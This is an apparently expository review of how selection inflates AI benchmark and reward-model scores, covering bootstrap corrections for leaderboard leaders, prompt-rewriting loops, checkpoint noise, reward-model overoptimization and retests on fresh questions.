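On a test of n independent questions, the score of a model with true pass rate v varies by luck with a standard deviation of √(v(1 − v)/n). If the candidates are equally capable, the winning score therefore overstates the model's true pass rate by an average amount proportional to 1/√n. This amount changes much more slowly with the number of candidates, K, growing roughly like √(2 ln K) when K is large. The table gives the average overstatement in percentage points for models that all have a true pass rate of 50%, assuming their scores are independent.

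| Candidates | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,600 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Four times as many questions halve the overstatement, while ten times as many candidates, from 10 to 100, raise it by about 63%.

Models on a leaderboard usually answer the same questions, so the errors in their scores are correlated. An easy set of questions, for example, raises all the scores together. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overestimated 75% of the time, and the chooser picks an overestimated one. If the errors are always the same, both options are overestimated half the time and underestimated half the time, so the chosen estimate is right on average.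 For normal errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair of candidates, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by 29%.

How much the winning score on a real leaderboard overstates capability depends on how close the top models are and how often they succeed and fail on the same questions. A formula based only on the number of models and questions omits both factors.

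### Resampling a leaderboard

Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement from the results of every model on every task. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software issues from 12 code repositories. If they could draw many fresh sets of 500 issues and test all the systems again, they could see directly how far the winners' scores exceed their long-run averages. Instead, they draw repeatedly from the 500 tasks they have, a technique called the bootstrap:

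1. They make 268 random draws from the 500 tasks, putting each task back before the next draw. Each task brings the results of all 173 systems with it, which preserves any tendency of the systems to succeed and fail together.
2. They score and rank all the systems on the tasks drawn.
3. They take the system that comes first and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the 268 draws.
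4. They repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. They multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a score based on 268 tasks is noisier than one based on 500.

The result is the amount to subtract from the leader's score. The same calculation gives adjustments for second place, third place and so on, and each applies to whichever system holds that rank. Among equally capable systems, luck tends to inflate the top scores and deflate the bottom ones.

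An ordinary bootstrap would make 500 draws instead of 268, but it treats accidental gaps as real ones. If two systems are equally capable but one happened to score a point higher, that system starts every resample with a one-point advantage, and the estimated overstatement comes out too low. Making fewer draws adds more luck to each resample, which swamps such small gaps. Xu and colleagues call their version, which makes m draws from N tasks, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, and set m to N^0.9. They prove that it removes the main part of the bias, the part that shrinks like 1/√N, if the tasks are independent and the models fall into groups of exactly equal capability. They describe these exact ties as an idealization of models too close to tell apart.

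### Results on 14 benchmarks

In February 2026, two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. The estimated overstatement is 1.12 points for first place alone. Because of the tie, Xu and colleagues average the estimates for first and second place, which gives an overstatement of 0.90 points and an adjusted score of 78.3%.

The order of the top systems is even less certain than their scores. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place system, which scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also find the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of each system's results, and group systems into a tier if their ranges all share at least one rank. The leading tier has 13 systems, or 29 if the ranges must cover 99% of the results.

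The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement in the current leaders' scores. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only when their lead is larger than the overstatement. This test is rough because each previous record was also a winning score, so some of the overstatement cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

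The full study covers 14 benchmarks, including tests of customer service (Tau2-Bench), instruction following and general chat. The table gives seven of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Leader's score | Adjusted score | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
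| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

Across all 14 tests, the adjustments range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceed one point. The two largest are for tests with only 50 tasks. On 12 of the 14 tests, the leading tier has more than one model. The number of close rivals affects the adjustment more than the total number of models does, since the airline test, with seven models, has a far larger adjustment than AlpacaEval 2, with 208.

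A benchmark would need many more tasks to reduce the overstatement substantially. Xu and colleagues estimate that, if the systems and the kind of task stayed the same, SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected overstatement to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

### How accurate the corrections are

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They used one half to rank the models and calculate the adjustment, and the other to rescore the chosen models. The adjustment reduced the size of the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73 points across the benchmarks. Both figures are for half-sized tests, where the overstatement is about 1.4 times as large as on the full benchmarks.

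The correction worked better on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the leader's average error from 1.96 points to 0.18. On the LiveBench instruction-following test, it left an error of 3.22 points, down from 7.83. On the airline test, it overshot by 1.59 points.

In a second check, they simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true capabilities. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average before the adjustment and 0.21 points after it. The typical (root-mean-square) error in a winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the adjustment subtracts an average overstatement and luck varies from winner to winner. Shrinking each score towards the average of the whole pool removed only about a fifth of the bias, probably because the 173 systems differ so widely that a prior fitted to all of them hardly lowers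 the leaders' scores.

In the simplest example, two models have true pass rates of 50% and 50.5% on a 500-task test. The weaker model wins 43% of the time, so the winner's true rate averages 50.28%, barely better than the 50.25% from choosing by coin toss. The winner's score averages 51.5%, and the correction removes most of that overstatement. If the true rates are instead 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins and its score is almost exactly right on average, but the correction still subtracts about 0.18 points, so it slightly understates a clear leader's true rate.

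The estimates also depend on the number of draws and on how the tasks are related. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, setting the number of draws with exponents between 0.4 and 0.9 gives adjustments between 1.91 and 1.12 points, and Xu and colleagues use the exponent that gives the smallest adjustment. When they allowed luck to affect all tasks from the same repository together, the adjustment barely changed, at 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 systems to 4. On the telecom test, grouping tasks by the type of customer problem raised the adjustment from 0.18 points to 1.05, but the higher figure is unreliable because there were only three types.

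### Errors that resampling cannot detect

Resampling uses a model's score on the full benchmark as a proxy for its true capability. Suppose a model with a true pass rate of 60% has memorised a 500-task test and scores 95%, while no other model scores above 80%. It comes first in practically every resample, with an average score of 95%, so it is the only model in the leading tier and its estimated overstatement is close to zero, although the actual overstatement is 35 points. Splitting the tasks into halves does not help, because the model scores about 95% on both.

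A grader that mistakes one model's output format for a correct answer has the same effect. Xu and colleagues say that leaked answers, selective reporting and repeated submissions tuned to the leaderboard can add biases beyond the one they correct. They use each model's recorded answers, so they do not account for luck in a single run.

These estimates therefore leave out the errors that could make a higher score imply lower expected capability, so they can't be used to tell whether this happens among the highest scores. The top-scoring model may still be the best choice even if its score needs a large adjustment, and a small adjustment doesn't rule out that the model had access to the test answers.

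### Tuning on benchmark questions

Developers use benchmark questions to improve systems as well as compare them, for example by trying many prompts and revising the best ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this adaptive benchmarking. They argue that a developer should report how well the whole procedure works, measured by tuning with a given budget and then testing the deployed prompt on fresh questions. That score tends to be lower than the winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it.

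The study tested 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. For each model, it generated prompts by random search and with DSPy, a tool that optimizes prompts automatically, at four budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens. It then scored the shortlisted prompts on a separate pool of questions.

The simplest way to report the result is to score every shortlisted prompt on the whole pool and quote the highest score. Zhang and colleagues instead propose SIREN, a method that repeatedly splits the pool in two. For each split, it gives more weight to prompts that score higher on one part, then uses those weights to average the prompts' scores on the other part. As a reference, the researchers calculated the value of this weighting rule over 100,000 random splits of the same results. The highest score exceeded the reference by 1.01 to 3.06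 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it.

Luck accounts for only part of these gaps. SIREN weights each prompt in proportion to e raised to the power of its score, with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt that is 10 percentage points more accurate gets only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, and a winning prompt may exceed it because the prompt really is better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps can mix estimation error with differences between the reporting rules.

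Another of their comparisons gives a better idea of the overstatement. They chose the best prompt on one part of the pool, scored it on the other, and averaged the results over repeated splits. The table gives both results in points above the reference.

| Subject and tuning method | Highest score on the whole pool | Score of chosen prompts on held-out questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
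| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

By this measure, the winning score overstates the chosen prompt's accuracy by less than one point. This estimate may be slightly high, because a prompt chosen using only some of the questions is sometimes worse than one chosen using all of them.

The choice of reference also affects what counts as a wrong decision. Zhang and colleagues asked whether each method correctly indicated that tuning had improved on the default prompt. Against their reference, the highest score was wrong in 67 of 176 cases and SIREN in 9. In one of these cases, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with the default prompt. For the tuned version, the reference was 19.3%, the highest score was 21.4%, and the held-out score of the chosen prompts was 21.1%. Concluding that tuning helped is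 a mistake by this reference, but the held-out score gives a developer who plans to deploy the best prompt some reason to believe it.

These experiments used separate questions for tuning and for the final choice, so they do not measure what happens when the same questions guide every round. Systems that rewrite their own instructions often reuse questions this way, and each round can build on lucky scores from the one before.

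### Variation between training steps

A model's score also depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the random starting weights, the order of the data and the step at which training stops. Heineman and colleagues trained ten one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights, and ten more that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks on which these models' scores varied a lot also tended to fluctuate a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² values of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore gauge this noise from one training run instead of several.

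The 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points on ARC Challenge. If their scores are spread evenly around the average, a developer who reports the best one as the result of a training recipe overstates the recipe's typical score by about 0.85 points. This overstatement is as large as the adjustment for the leaders of SWE-bench Verified, and resampling the questions would not account for it.

Whether noise of this size matters depends on how far apart the competing models are. Heineman and colleagues calculated the ratio of the gap between the best and worst models to the fluctuation between checkpoints, after scaling both by the average score. Using small models trained on 25 datasets, they then measured how often the better of two datasets for a small model was also better for a larger one. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings agreed, while the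 gap or the fluctuation alone predicted it poorly.

They also tested whether the ratio could identify poor questions. Of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam, 20 had errors in at least 5% of their questions, and 10 of those were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7, so this is weak evidence that the ratio can find faulty answer keys.

Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints raised the agreement between small and larger models from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks. Adding questions helped less than would be expected from sampling error alone. On some benchmarks, the gains levelled off after about 1,000 questions. Scores on a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, fluctuated less between checkpoints than scores on a machine-written test with about 30,000 questions.

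Changing the measure had a larger effect. Heineman and colleagues calculated how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking its answers right or wrong. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, this raised the ratio of gap to fluctuation from 2.0 to 41.8. But a model can give a correct program more probability and still not write one that works, so choosing by this measure reduces noise but introduces a different error.

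## Experiments that compare selected scores with known quality

In some experiments, researchers have both the noisy score and a much better measure of quality, so they can see how selection affects each. When language models chose among rewrites of their own instructions, true quality usually rose more slowly than the score or stayed flat. When reward models chose among many answers to the same question, true quality sometimes fell, by up to about 17 percentage points.

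### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang gave open-weight Qwen language models a one-sentence instruction and had them revise it over 20 rounds. In each round, the model saw the current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote up to four new versions. A program scored the versions on the same set of 16, 64 or 256 selection questions throughout the run. It adopted the best new version if that version scored higher than the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

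The tasks were sorting questions by answer type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang wrote down the design and hypotheses of their main study before starting it, and ran greedy acceptance eight times in each setting. The table gives the averages in percentage points. The overstatement is the final instruction's selection score minus its held-out accuracy.

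| Model and task | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Overstatement, 16 questions | Overstatement, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions in the selection set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, but made no clear difference on the other tasks.

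True quality did not clearly fall in any of these settings. The closest case was Banking77 with 16 questions, where selection scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7. In an earlier exploratory study with three runs, accuracy on this task fell by 5.4 points, but the drop was not statistically significant and the main study did not reproduce it.

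A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained a lot when it started from a one-sentence instruction, mostly in the first round, so Hu and Tang also started it from an instruction that was already good. With 16 selection questions, its selection scores then rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. With 256 questions, the selection scores rose by only 6.0 and 3.6 points, but held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0 points.

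### How a run of improvements can make a model worse

Hu and Tang use a selection model to explain how performance could decline while every accepted change appears to help. They assume that the rewrites' true effects are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that measurement adds normal errors with standard deviation e. All the rewrites in a round share part of this error, because the program compares them with the same current instruction. If that instruction scored badly by chance on the selection questions, every rewrite looks like an improvement.

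In the extreme case, every rewrite is equally harmful (s = 0 and μ < 0), and the program draws new selection questions each round. If p is the probability that at least one rewrite appears to be an improvement, true performance falls by an average of |μ|p per round, even though every accepted change appears to improve it.

For example, suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points. Suppose also that the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is typical for 16 questions in these experiments. A single rewrite then looks like an improvement 40% of the time, and at least one of four does 87% of the time, so accuracy falls by about 1.7 points per round on average. With 256 questions, the standard deviation is 2 points, at least one of four rewrites looks like an improvement 50% of the time, and accuracy falls by an average of 1 point per round.

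This decline can happen without a score reversal. The rewrites are all equally bad, so a higher score among them doesn't indicate a better rewrite. The decline happens because the developer treats a rewrite and the current instruction as equally promising before the test, when rewrites are usually worse. A developer who knows this can require a minimum measured gain before adopting a rewrite. If the errors are independent, the best minimum for a single decision is −μe²/s², where μ is the average effect of a rewrite, s is the spread of those effects and e is the size of the error. If μ is −2 points, s is 4 and e is 8, a rewrite would have to score at least 8 points higher than the current instruction.

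The experiments confirmed parts of this account. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and rewrites lowered performance by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting. Hu and Tang also replayed single decisions with fresh selection questions. The average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points with 16 questions and raised it by 0.50 points with 128.

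Yet quality did not drift downwards over whole runs, probably because they reused their selection questions. An instruction that wins by luck keeps its inflated score on those questions, so later rewrites have to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and say that their data are consistent with it but do not isolate it as the cause. In one exploratory comparison on TREC, with three runs of each kind, loops that drew fresh questions every round accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points, while loops that reused questions accepted 16 and gained 21.3.

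In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite, including those the program rejected, on the held-out questions, so they could compare scores with true quality within each round. In all nine settings, the top-scoring rewrite was better on average than the others in its round. With 16 questions, its true advantage over the round's average was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. The selection model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064, or 0.034 when Hu and Tang used the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal one. Higher scores therefore implied better rewrites on average, but comparing winners with averages could miss a narrow range over which quality fell as scores rose.

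### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

Hu and Tang tried three alternatives to greedy acceptance. The first accepts a rewrite only if its lead is statistically significant under McNemar's test, which counts the questions that the model answers correctly under only one of the two instructions. The second, a Bayesian rule, uses a pilot study to estimate μ and s, and accepts a rewrite only if its expected true effect is positive. The third, select-then-confirm, chooses a rewrite on half the selection questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.

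In single decisions with 16 fresh questions, the Bayesian rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted rewrites less often, in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the rewrites it accepted were still harmful.

Over whole runs, none of the rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points below it on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, but neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test finished 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for the smaller model on TREC and 12.3 points below for the larger one. In those 16 runs, the test accepted three changes and greedy acceptance accepted 41. Early rewrites on TREC were often large improvements, and the test rejected most of them for lack of evidence. Reusing the questions may already have made greedy acceptance strict, in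 which case the stricter rules mostly rejected real improvements.

Validation scores overstated the gains from two published prompt optimizers. GEPA revises a program's instructions after examining its failures. With 16 validation questions, its scores rose by 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, while the true gains were 19.2 and 1.2. In a further set of runs, Hu and Tang extended the search from 1,000 evaluations to 2,250. The true gain rose from 17.5 to 18.5 points on TREC and from 2.9 to 3.7 on Banking77, so searching longer on 16 questions did not make the chosen program worse. MIPROv2, which searches a fixed list of proposed instructions, may have reduced accuracy on Banking77. Its scores there rose by 5.0 points while true accuracy fell by 1.6, with a standard error of 0.9.

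Hu and Tang removed the average bias in the reported gain by scoring only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. Individual estimates were still typically wrong by about 6 points.

### The original reward-model curves

Research on reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, shows clearer falls in true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much developers can optimize for such a model's score before quality falls. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments of pairs of answers, selected answers by a proxy's score, and tracked the gold score of those answers.

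As selection became stronger, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N selection from K candidates, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln K − (K − 1)/K

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, R is the gain in gold score, and d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the model's usual ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

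The formula implies that R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with K, the two points can be far apart in K. If the gold score peaks at 25 candidates, it returns to its starting level only at about 23,000.

Larger proxy models and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot explain the fall in gold scores. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

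The same pattern appeared when they trained a language model by reinforcement learning to raise the proxy score. The points on these curves are successive versions of the model, so the experiment resembles choosing among checkpoints. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest proxy score would have chosen a late one with a lower gold score than an earlier one. But training had pushed every checkpoint towards a high proxy score, and a benchmark that plays no part in training does not have this effect. The gold score is also a model's output, so these results show disagreement between two reward models and do not measure human satisfaction.

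### Later experiments on reward models

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can improve steadily, decline immediately, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case of steady improvement despite an inaccurate score, in which a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount but still ranks them perfectly.

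Khalaf and colleagues also state, too strongly, that the curve for best-of-N selection can change direction at most once, whatever the true reward. Suppose the top 0.1% of answers by score are right, the next 4.9% wrong, the next 35% right and the remaining 60% wrong. The selected answer is then right 35% of the time with one candidate, 70% with five, 10% with a hundred and 99% with five thousand, so the curve changes direction twice. The claim holds if the share of right answers changes direction at most once as the score rises.

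*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured true quality by checking whether answers were correct. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and an OpenAssistant reward model chose one. The paper compared this method with choosing the most typical answer. A second network predicted the reward model's internal representation of each answer, and the answer with the most accurate prediction counted as the most typical. This network was trained only on Llama's answers to GSM8K training questions.

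| Test | Reward model, best accuracy at any number of candidates | Reward model, 512 candidates | Most typical answer, 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% |

Accuracy fell on all three tests as the chosen answer's reward score rose. Yu and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty for unusual answers from the reward score, which made accuracy fall less. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, however, choosing answers by the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward score.

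*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also describes a prompt-optimization example reported by Wahi in 2026. One change to a prompt raised the measured agreement between a model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model copy the references' vocabulary, but the model's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, stayed flat.

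### How often reward models fail among their top scores

Gui and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. Their theorems link a decline under best-of-N selection to the quality of the very highest-scoring candidates. They had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored every answer both with and without the question shown, which made 16 conditions across the two datasets.

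When the reward model's input included the question, accuracy never fell by a statistically clear amount as the number of candidates grew. Without the question, accuracy fell clearly only on MATH-500 with the reward model Tulu-3 8B, where it peaked at 4 candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256. When Gui and colleagues replaced the question with a placeholder, the fall shrank to 0.8 points, which could be chance. The missing question therefore does not explain the larger fall. In the condition with that fall, they had also presented the answer as a user message, an unusual input that may have made the reward model's scores less reliable.

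They next used public data on 13 reward models and five tests, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Four language models had supplied the 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of test and reward model, the top four answers by score were right at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the programming test, MBPP+. The table shows how often each of these reward models scored a right answer above a wrong one, where chance would give 50%.

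| Reward model | Right answer scored higher | Best number of candidates | Fall in accuracy by 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The evidence for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B is weak after allowing for the number of combinations tested. In the last four rows, picking a single answer at random worked best, and the reward models ranked programs worse than chance. Selecting by such a model's scores can do harm even without rare, extreme errors, because worse programs generally get higher scores.

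The wrong programs with the highest scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to have valid syntax, a description of the function and explanatory text around the code. Gui and colleagues caution that these features may not have caused the high scores.

### Predicting the failures

Since a decline depends on the top of the ranking, Gui and colleagues asked whether a developer could detect one in advance. They split the questions into two halves and, on one half, compared the accuracy of the top four answers with the average for all answers. If the top four were less accurate, they found the best number of candidates, then checked whether limiting selection to that number improved accuracy on the other half. A limit clearly helped in nine of the 130 halves, eight of them in programming.

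When a case where the limit helped is paired with one where it didn't, the top-four measure is worse for the case where it helped 98.3% of the time. The figure for the ordinary measure, how often a right answer outscores a wrong one, is 97.2%, and the difference could easily be chance. In these data, a developer could have found nearly all the failures with a standard check of ranking accuracy. For the six programming combinations in the table, limiting the number of candidates raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average.

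A developer can measure the spread of the highest scores without knowing any right answers, but this spread identified the correct case only 35.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The theorems about heavy tails concern the errors, so this result doesn't contradict them. The highest scores can be widely spread because some right answers score very high or because some wrong answers do, and the scores alone don't show which. Kwa and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they looked for heavy-tailed errors in the distribution of reward scores.

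A reward model's failures also depend on which language model wrote the answers. Among programs written by Llama-3-8B, the four that the reward model Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, but its top four among Claude 3 Haiku's programs were correct 13 points less often than average. With Haiku's programs, accuracy also fell by 17.8 points as the number of candidates increased from the best number to 32. The other five reward models in the table also did well on some language models' programs and badly on others'.

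This may explain why two experiments on GSM8K seem to conflict. Both used the 1-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model to choose among another model's answers. Yu and colleagues used answers from Llama-3.2-3B and found that accuracy rose and then fell. Gui and colleagues used answers from Qwen2.5-7B and found a fall of only 0.7 points, which could be chance.

### From choosing answers to choosing models

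The additive model and the theorems about when a higher score implies lower expected quality apply to both answers and AI models. A reward model scores each answer once, so a single error can determine which answer is selected, but an AI model's benchmark score averages hundreds of judgments, so independent errors mostly cancel out.

Errors that recur across a model's answers do not average out. If a language model writes polished code whether or not the code works, a reward model that overrates polish will consistently overrate that language model. The failures on MBPP+ therefore matter to developers who rank models with a learned judge. Running the programs against good tests avoids this particular error.

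The effect of selection also depends on the number of candidates. The largest fall that Yu and colleagues reported came with 512 candidates, far more than the number of checkpoints most developers have. But on MBPP+, choosing among only 32 answers made results worse. The potential loss is smaller for checkpoints than for answers. An answer is either right or wrong, whereas the best and worst checkpoints of a typical fine-tuning run differ by only a few points, so a wrong choice loses at most that difference.

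Hu and Tang's experiments are closer to a developer's usual problem, because each candidate's score is an average over questions with known answers. They found large overstatements but no clear case in which higher-scoring rewrites were worse. But their candidates were instructions for one model, and none of these experiments leaked the test answers to only some candidates. To measure how a leak affects rankings, a researcher could train several models whose capabilities are known and differ, add the test questions to the training data of a random few, and rank all the models on both the leaked test and fresh questions. If the leak lifted weak models above strong ones that had not seen the test, expected capability would fall towards the top of the ranking on the leaked test.

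## Leaderboards rescored on fresh questions

Published models differ in capability, and some have probably trained on questions from old benchmarks. Testing the same models on newly written questions therefore approximates the experiment just described, except that the leaked questions weren't assigned to models at random. In most such retests, models with higher original scores also did better on the new questions. No retest with published scores clearly shows new scores falling as original scores rise among the top scorers, but few include enough top scorers to detect such a pattern.

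### How a retest can reveal a reversal

Let T be a model's score on the fresh questions. If these questions are of the same kind as the old ones, and luck on them averages zero at every level of the original score S, then

E[T | S = s] = E[V | S = s]

The average fresh score of the models that originally scored s therefore estimates the posterior mean. This estimate requires no assumptions about the prior or the errors in the original scores, so a retest is the most direct check for a reversal among real models. Unlike splitting the old questions in half, a retest can also expose memorised answers.

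To look for a score reversal, a researcher can plot each model's fresh score against its original score and fit a flexible curve, for instance by averaging the fresh scores within successive bands of original scores. A reversal is a range of original scores over which the curve falls.

As in the normal case, ordinary luck in the original scores flattens this curve but does not make it slope downward, so high scorers tend to lose some of their lead on a retest even when nothing is wrong with the original test. A slope between 0 and 1 is the usual winner's curse, and a reversal requires a negative slope. Luck in the fresh scores scatters the points around the curve without changing its slope.

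A correlation or a line of best fit can hide a reversal among the top-scoring models. Suppose 95 models have original scores spread evenly between 40% and 80%, and each repeats its original score on the retest. Five more models have memorised the old test, and they score 90% on it but only 50% on the retest. The correlation between old and new scores is still about 0.75, and the line of best fit has a slope of about 0.66. But roughly three-quarters of the other models do better on the retest than the five with the highest original scores.

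A retest also has the least data at the top of the curve. Leading models often have nearly equal scores, so luck can reorder them even without a reversal. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of neighbouring entries at the top of SWE-bench Verified and could not establish a difference within any pair. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) examined the leading models on ten benchmarks and found that the highest rankings were the most fragile.

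A retest can also miss large score errors when they are rare. If one model in a hundred has such an error, a retest of 60 models has a 55% chance of including no such model.

### Rebuilt image tests

The best-known retest is from computer vision. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the tests for two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, after researchers had tuned models against the originals for almost a decade. They drew new images from the same sources and labelled them following the original instructions. The new tests had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

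Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models barely changed. The fitted lines, in percentages, were

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

Both slopes are greater than 1, so the higher-scoring models lost fewer points. If years of tuning had mainly fitted models to the old images, the later, higher-scoring models should have lost more.

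These are straight lines, which could hide a bend, but the scores at the top are also evidence against a reversal. On CIFAR-10, the model with the highest original accuracy, 98.4%, also had the highest new accuracy, 95.5%. On ImageNet, the model originally in fourth place came first on the new test and the original leader came third, but both scored 72.2% to the nearest tenth. Their original scores differed by only 0.4 points.

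The overall fall in accuracy probably reflects harder images more than inflated scores. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, each requiring a different level of agreement among human labellers that an image showed the named object. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the version with the easiest images. They acknowledge that tuning may still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which would not affect the choice of model.

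### Public and private leaderboards on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner version of this test. It splits each competition's test data into a public part, used for the live leaderboard, and a private part, used for the final result. When the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

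They looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, a line fitted to the public and private scores lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. The exception was a competition whose organisers had not split the data randomly. Four other competitions had large average gaps, but their test data were very small in some respect. One had a private test of 100 examples, and another took all its data from seven people. In these five competitions, the gap between public and private scores was smaller among the very best submissions, which is the opposite of what a reversal would produce.

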